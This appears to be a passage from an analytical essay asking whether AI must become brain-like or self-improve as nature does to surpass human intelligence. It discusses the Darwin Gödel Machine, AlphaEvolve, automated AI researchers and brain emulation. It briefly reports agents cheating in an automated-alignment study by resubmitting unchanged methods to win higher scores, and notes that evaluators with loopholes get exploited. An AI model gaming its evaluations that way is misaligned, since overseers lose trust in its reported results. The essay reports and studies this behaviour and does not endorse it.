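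Networks and brains are likely to converge somewhat, because wolves are more like dogs than like chairs, and a system that missed this would make poor predictions. But two systems can agree on which things are similar without working it out in the same way. The networks that Qian and colleagues tested had become more like one another without becoming more like the monkeys, perhaps because they had all learned from the same photographs. Studies may also conflict partly because they measure brains at different levels of detail. Brain scans average over many neurons, so they can show broad similarities that disappear when researchers record from small groups of neurons.

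Some networks recognise objects more accurately than people but predict the activity of monkeys' neurons less well than weaker networks do. This is the strongest evidence against the claim that AI must become like a natural mind to surpass human intelligence, but it covers only a narrow task. Outsiders cannot compare the models that proved theorems in 2026 with brains because they do not have access to them. A defender of the claim could also argue that alignment scores do not detect the algorithm that networks and brains share, but in that case the rising scores of the early years were not evidence for the claim either.

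Scaling up data and computation makes networks' mistakes more like a primate's, and it raises neural alignment up to a point. Beyond that point, people who want a machine to see as they do will probably have to train it for that purpose, as Linsley and colleagues did with the ClickMe marks.

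## Does self-improvement have to work as it does in nature?

A machine that thinks unlike a brain might still have to improve itself as natural minds do. Natural minds have improved in three ways. Evolution changes what animals inherit, individuals develop and learn during their lives, and culture lets people pass on what they have learned. Researchers use "self-improvement" for several processes in machines, some of which resemble these natural processes much more closely than others.

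### What can improve

The simplest process is learning within a fixed method. Training changes a network's weights, but people choose its design and its learning rule. In self-play, a system also produces its own practice. AlphaZero always faced an opponent of its own strength, so its games got harder as it got better. But people had still designed the framework in which it learned, as the mathematician Klainerman (2026) points out in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*

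A system can also change its own program or the way it trains. If these changes make it better at finding further changes, the result is recursive self-improvement. I. J. Good described an extreme form in 1965. He argued that a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual activity would also surpass them at designing machines, so it could design a better machine, which could design a better one still.

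| Kind of improvement | What changes | What usually stays fixed | Closest natural counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning within a fixed method | Knowledge and skills | The learning method | An individual's learning |
| Self-play | Skills and the difficulty of practice | The learning method and the rules of the game | An arms race between predators and prey |
| Changing one's own code or training | Tools, program or learning method | The test of success | Evolution of the ability to learn |
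| Recursive self-improvement | The means of improvement, repeatedly | Possibly nothing | Culture, especially science |

Individual people are poor examples of recursive self-improvement. In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, Walsh (2016) observes that people get better at a particular task much more easily than they get better at learning in general. Evolution took millions of years to improve brains, while culture has improved people's abilities much faster. Modern mathematicians can solve problems that Archimedes couldn't, mainly because they inherit better notation, methods and books. Anyone who wants a machine to improve quickly would do better to model it on a research community than on a single natural mind.

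Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a proposal that *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) dates to 2003, would rewrite its own code only after proving that the change would help it reach its goals. This has no natural counterpart, since mutations occur without any prior proof that they will help. Nobody has built a practical Gödel machine, because such proofs are infeasible for almost any realistic change. In principle, though, a machine could improve itself without trial and error.

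### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced the proof with a test. Their system improves a coding agent, which consists of an LLM and a program that gives it tools and instructions. The LLM's weights never change. The agent edits only the program, in rounds:

1. Choose a parent from an archive of agents, which starts with just one. The choice favours agents with high scores and few working offspring.
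2. Show another LLM a record of the parent failing a task, and ask it for one general improvement.
3. Have the parent make that change to a copy of its own program.
4. Test the new agent on ten programming tasks, and on more if it does well.
5. Add the new agent to the archive if it can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent. Otherwise, discard it.

The chance of choosing an agent is proportional to 1/(1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + n), where α is the share of tasks it solves and n is its number of working offspring. An agent that solves 50% of tasks and has four offspring has a weight of 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10. One that solves 40% and has no offspring has a weight of 0.27, so the system is almost three times as likely to choose the weaker agent, which gives less successful designs a chance to produce better ones.

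After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the tasks in SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, compared with 20% for the original. On the full Polyglot benchmark, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The changes were the kind a good programmer might make. One let the agent view and edit part of a file instead of the whole file, and another had it attempt a task several times and pick the best result. A run on SWE-bench took about two weeks and cost about $22,000.

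Zhang and colleagues also tested versions with parts of the method removed. The Polyglot scores below come from a sample of 50 tasks.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Original agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Keeps only the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |
| Original agent makes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Always builds on the best agent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Full method | 50.0% | 38.0% |

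On SWE-bench, almost two-thirds of the gain came without recursion, since the score reached 39% even when the original agent made every change. Letting improved agents make the changes added 11 points. That is reasonable evidence that improved agents can be better at making further improvements, but the comparison isn't perfectly fair because the full method cost more than twice as much to run. Also, with at most 200 test tasks, chance alone could easily move a score by three or four points.

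People's work on the underlying model also mattered. When Zhang and colleagues replaced Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best agent's SWE-bench score rose to 59.5% without further self-modification. On Polyglot, the improvements the system had made with a smaller model, o3-mini, added only about one point when stronger models used them. Some of the changes may just have worked around o3-mini's weaknesses.

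The system can't change its rules for choosing parents and keeping offspring. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent*, some later systems can edit the procedure they use to modify themselves. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes another successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which is guided by a measure based on the biological idea of a clade, an ancestor and all its descendants.

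### AlphaEvolve

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve improves programs that people give it, some of which help to train the models it runs on. The user supplies a starting program and an evaluator, which is code that scores each attempt (Novikov, Vũ et al., 2025). AlphaEvolve picks a program from its database and shows it to an LLM, along with other attempts and their scores. The LLM proposes edits, and the evaluator runs the edited program, often on easy tests first to drop bad attempts before running harder ones. The database stores promising results for later rounds.

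AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a faster way to multiply two four-by-four matrices (grids of numbers). The school method takes 64 multiplications. In 1969, Volker Strassen found a way to multiply two-by-two matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight, and applying it at two levels multiplies four-by-four matrices with 7 × 7 = 49. AlphaEvolve found a method that uses 48 and works for complex numbers. The saving grows with matrix size because the method can treat a large matrix as a grid of smaller ones. For matrices with 1,024 rows and columns, applying the method at five levels takes 48⁵ multiplications instead of 49⁵, about 10% fewer.

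Novikov and colleagues also tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 mathematical problems. It matched the best known construction in about 75% of them and beat it in about 20%. Evolution contributed to such results. In tests, AlphaEvolve did worse when the LLM always started from the original program instead of building on earlier attempts. It also did worse with only a small LLM, so selection couldn't fully make up for its weaker suggestions.

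AlphaEvolve has sped up its own development slightly. It made an important operation in training Google's Gemini models 23% faster, which cut total training time by 1%. AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini models, so this is a form of recursive self-improvement, but a slow one. Novikov and colleagues report that each round of feedback takes months, and even if every round saved another 1%, ten rounds would cut training time by less than 10%.

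People still have to define success. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts spent many months working out which constraints and rewards would lead AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. An evaluator with a loophole will reward programs that exploit it.

### Selection without survival

*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) explains that AlphaEvolve's loop imitates natural selection, with the LLM supplying mutations and the evaluator measuring fitness. The Darwin Gödel Machine uses the same ideas and also preserves many lineages. But mutations in nature occur regardless of what an organism needs, whereas an LLM reads earlier attempts and proposes changes that are likely to help. It can do this because it has learned from human writing, so these systems rely on human culture as much as on evolutionary methods.

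Systems like the Darwin Gödel Machine leave out survival and self-reproduction. A bacterium has to find food, repair itself and copy itself, whereas an agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine runs on electricity that people pay for, and a separate program stores it and controls when it reproduces. The closest thing to survival is the requirement that a new agent can still edit code, which only about half of new agents met on SWE-bench. Unlike an extinct species, a weak agent that passes can stay in the archive and produce offspring much later.

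Leaving out competition for survival can be an advantage. A wheat breeder chooses which plants to keep and doesn't need them to compete with weeds, so the breeder can select much more directly for yield. Jaeger would say that a machine bred this way still has no goals of its own, but wheat has none either, and breeding can still increase its yield.

Klainerman compares self-improving AI with attempts to create life from ordinary chemicals. Chemists have made many of the components, but nobody has assembled them into a cell that sustains and copies itself. Klainerman thinks AI is in a similar position, because improving components under human direction is very different from a process that keeps itself going. The comparison is a good reason to doubt that AI has begun to improve on its own, but a machine could surpass people while still depending on them for electricity, repairs and even new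 ideas about its design.

Klainerman also asks what error a machine could minimise to discover calculus or the theory of evolution. Nobody can write down such a formula, but natural selection didn't have one either. It favoured animals that left more descendants, and eventually produced people who could invent calculus. A simple measure of success can therefore lead to abilities it doesn't directly measure. But natural selection took billions of years, and people then needed thousands of years of culture, so Klainerman's is still a fair question for anybody who predicts rapid progress.

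### AI systems as AI researchers

In 2026, AI agents began to do parts of AI research well. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 try to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small language models, including deception, sycophancy and invented claims. Five agents worked on each problem for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed training methods, tried each one for about 30 minutes and shared the results. To score well, a method had to work on several tests without making the model noticeably less capable.

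The best methods reduced all ten failures, including on a test the agents never saw. Chen and colleagues also collected ideas for seven of the failures from 28 experienced researchers. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. An agent cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a researcher.

But the researchers had up to eight hours to develop an idea and couldn't revise it after seeing results, whereas the agents' method was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat this as a direct contest. They also excluded the 2.4% of runs in which they caught agents cheating, for example by resubmitting an unchanged method to get a higher score by chance. In a separate experiment, agents running on Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of Opus 4.8, which came close to the released model on the ten failures.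 So one AI system can already do a useful part of training another.

Chen and colleagues could measure whether a method worked because they had chosen the tests in advance. Much research has no such tests, so somebody has to judge which proposals are worth pursuing.

The quality of that judgement matters more when there are many proposals. Suppose a judge chooses among eight proposals in a three-round knockout. If the judge is right 80% of the time in each comparison, the best proposal has a 0.8³, or 51%, chance of winning. At 60% accuracy, its chance is 22%, not far above the 12.5% from choosing at random.

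Some mistakes may also go unnoticed by every judge, and agents can't learn to avoid a mistake without some signal that they have made it. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that automated safety research could contain systematic errors that neither people nor agents notice, leaving developers confident in a system that isn't safe.

### Can quantity make up for quality?

In *Continually Self-Improving AI*, Yang (2026) defines such an AI as one that "can autonomously and continually improve itself better than its human creators can improve it". It would have to keep adding knowledge to its weights without forgetting what it already knew, produce training material that improves it further than human-made material can, and choose its own learning method. The definition assumes a neural network with an expensive pretraining phase, but it doesn't require the network to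 resemble a brain or develop like one.

Yang tested the three abilities separately. In one experiment, a model learned how documents in a fixed collection relate to one another, wrote new documents based on the old ones, and trained on both. This closed 43% of the gap to a model trained on 20 times as much distinct text, and a larger model closed 58%. In another experiment, LLMs proposed changes to a training method, tested them, and used the results to propose more. Their changes raised a small model's score on mathematics problems from 48% to 69%.

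Yang thinks AI does this by making up for lower quality with quantity. Models write worse text than humans but can always write more of it, and AI researchers are less capable than human researchers but don't get tired. The experiments support this within limits. The search mostly found better settings rather than fundamentally new methods, and Yang didn't test whether its discoveries would work on larger models. Quantity helps only if an experiment or a good judge can pick out the best ideas.

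Natural selection relies on quantity too, since most mutations are useless or harmful. Machines already improve as nature does in this respect, but nobody had to copy an organism to make them do so. Trying many things and keeping what works is a sensible strategy for any system that can't predict what will work.

### Doubts about runaway improvement

A machine can improve itself by learning from the results of what it tries. AlphaZero learned from who won each game, and the Darwin Gödel Machine learns from which programs pass their tests. Evolution works in a similar way, because the environment determines which animals survive. *Self-improving AI* (Hall, 2007) reports that, after half a century of failed attempts to build a machine that improves itself indefinitely, the idea had become known as the "bootstrap fallacy". The name suggests people trying to lift themselves by their own boots,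 which would be a fair comparison if a machine had only what it already knew to learn from.

Walsh gives six reasons to doubt that machine intelligence will undergo runaway exponential growth. The most relevant to self-improvement is that being good at a task is different from being good at improving. By 2016, deep learning had made computers much better at recognising speech, but this hadn't improved deep learning itself. AlphaEvolve's work on Gemini has since weakened that argument, because writing programs, unlike recognising speech, is useful for building AI.

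Walsh's point about diminishing returns still holds. A system that starts with a score of 100 and gains 50, then 25, then 12.5, and so on, can improve forever without reaching 200. There may also be limits to intelligence itself, and some problems are too hard for any realistic computer. In *The Singularity May Be Near* (2017), Roman Yampolskiy answered all six of Walsh's arguments. He reached similar conclusions but thought a runaway more likely than Walsh did.

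Neither side of this dispute gives much support to the claim that AI must become like a natural, self-improving mind to surpass human intelligence. Walsh expected machines to reach superhuman intelligence within 30 or 40 years, perhaps with people doing much of the work of improving them. If humans score 100, a system that never reaches 200 can still be far ahead of them.

*Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (2024), by Edward Hughes and colleagues at Google DeepMind, sounds closer to the necessity claim. The idea of open-endedness comes from artificial life, a field that tries to reproduce evolution's endless production of new things in a computer. Hughes and colleagues call a system open-ended if what it produces is both novel and learnable to an observer. Someone who has studied its past products should still find later ones surprising, but seeing more of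 them should make the rest easier to predict. A ticking clock is learnable but soon stops being novel. Television static isn't learnable, because watching more of it doesn't help anyone predict what comes next. Science is open-ended because it produces discoveries that nobody expected and that people can then learn from.

They argue that a superhuman intelligence must be able to do this too, and that a model trained on a fixed collection of data eventually can't. This is persuasive for a machine meant to keep making discoveries. But evolution is only one open-ended process, and the definition covers what a system produces, not how it works. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, keeping old agents in an archive led to much better scores than keeping only the latest, which suggests that this feature of evolution is useful. But an engineer could keep old designs for the same reason without imitating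 evolution.

### Would a copied brain be hard to improve?

In *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010), David Chalmers gives a reason to think that imitating nature too closely could be a mistake. He calls a method of creating intelligence extendible if people can easily improve it to get more intelligent systems. If people reach human-level AI by an extendible method, they should soon be able to go further. Having children creates human-level intelligence, but it isn't obviously extendible, because parents can't get a genius by becoming better at reproduction.

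Brain emulation, which means running a detailed copy of a particular brain on a computer, has a similar problem. A more accurate copy of an average person's brain would still have average intelligence. Developers can enlarge an LLM, train it on more text, and use scaling laws to roughly predict the results, but nobody knows how to wire a billion extra neurons into a copied brain so that it thinks better. The copy would also inherit human limits, as Signorelli expects of any machine that is enough like a brain to be conscious.

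Chalmers expected machine learning to be extendible, and Walsh objected that learning algorithms often stop improving at a task, whatever people do to them. So far, Chalmers has been closer to the truth. METR has found that the length of the software tasks models can complete has been doubling every few months.

But an emulated brain could surpass people without becoming any cleverer. Suppose a computer ran 50,000 copies of one outstanding scientist at ten times normal speed. In a year, they could do as much thinking as 50,000 scientists do in ten years, which comes close to Genewein and colleagues' standard for superintelligence. Like Hinton's digital models, the copies could be immortal.

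Walsh's best-known objection is that a dog that thinks faster still can't play chess. This is less of a problem for copies of a scientist, who can already do research, but speed wouldn't help them reach an idea that the scientist never could. Unlike 50,000 different people, the copies would also share blind spots at first. They would still have to wait for slow experiments in biology or medicine.

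Researchers could also make an emulation extendible by trial and error, changing a copy slightly, testing it, and keeping the change if it helped, much as the Darwin Gödel Machine does with programs. If the copies were conscious, this would be a terrible way to treat them. Chalmers allows for both modified and faster emulations, so a copied brain might still lead to something more intelligent, but through those changes rather than through more faithful copying.

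Nobody can yet emulate a human brain, or even a mouse's. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* divides the task into recording a brain's activity, mapping its wiring and running a working model. In 2024, researchers published a complete wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 139,000 neurons. A simple model based on the diagram predicted which neurons take part in feeding and grooming. In March 2026, the company Eon Systems connected a model of this kind to a simulated fly body, though separate software handled much of the detailed movement.

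Researchers are much further from faithfully copying a mammal's brain. In 2025, a large collaboration published a map of one cubic millimetre of mouse cortex, with about half a billion synapses. The same year, a team used a Japanese supercomputer to simulate a whole mouse cortex of about ten million neurons, but the model combined data from many animals and ran slower than a living brain. Knowing the wiring also isn't enough. Biologists have had a nearly complete map of the connections between a worm's 302 neurons since 1986, and still can't reproduce everything the worm does.

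An emulated human brain is unlikely to be the first machine to surpass human intelligence. A human brain has about 600,000 times as many neurons as a fly's, so it would be much harder to emulate, and AI systems not copied from a brain are already proving new theorems and helping to train their successors.
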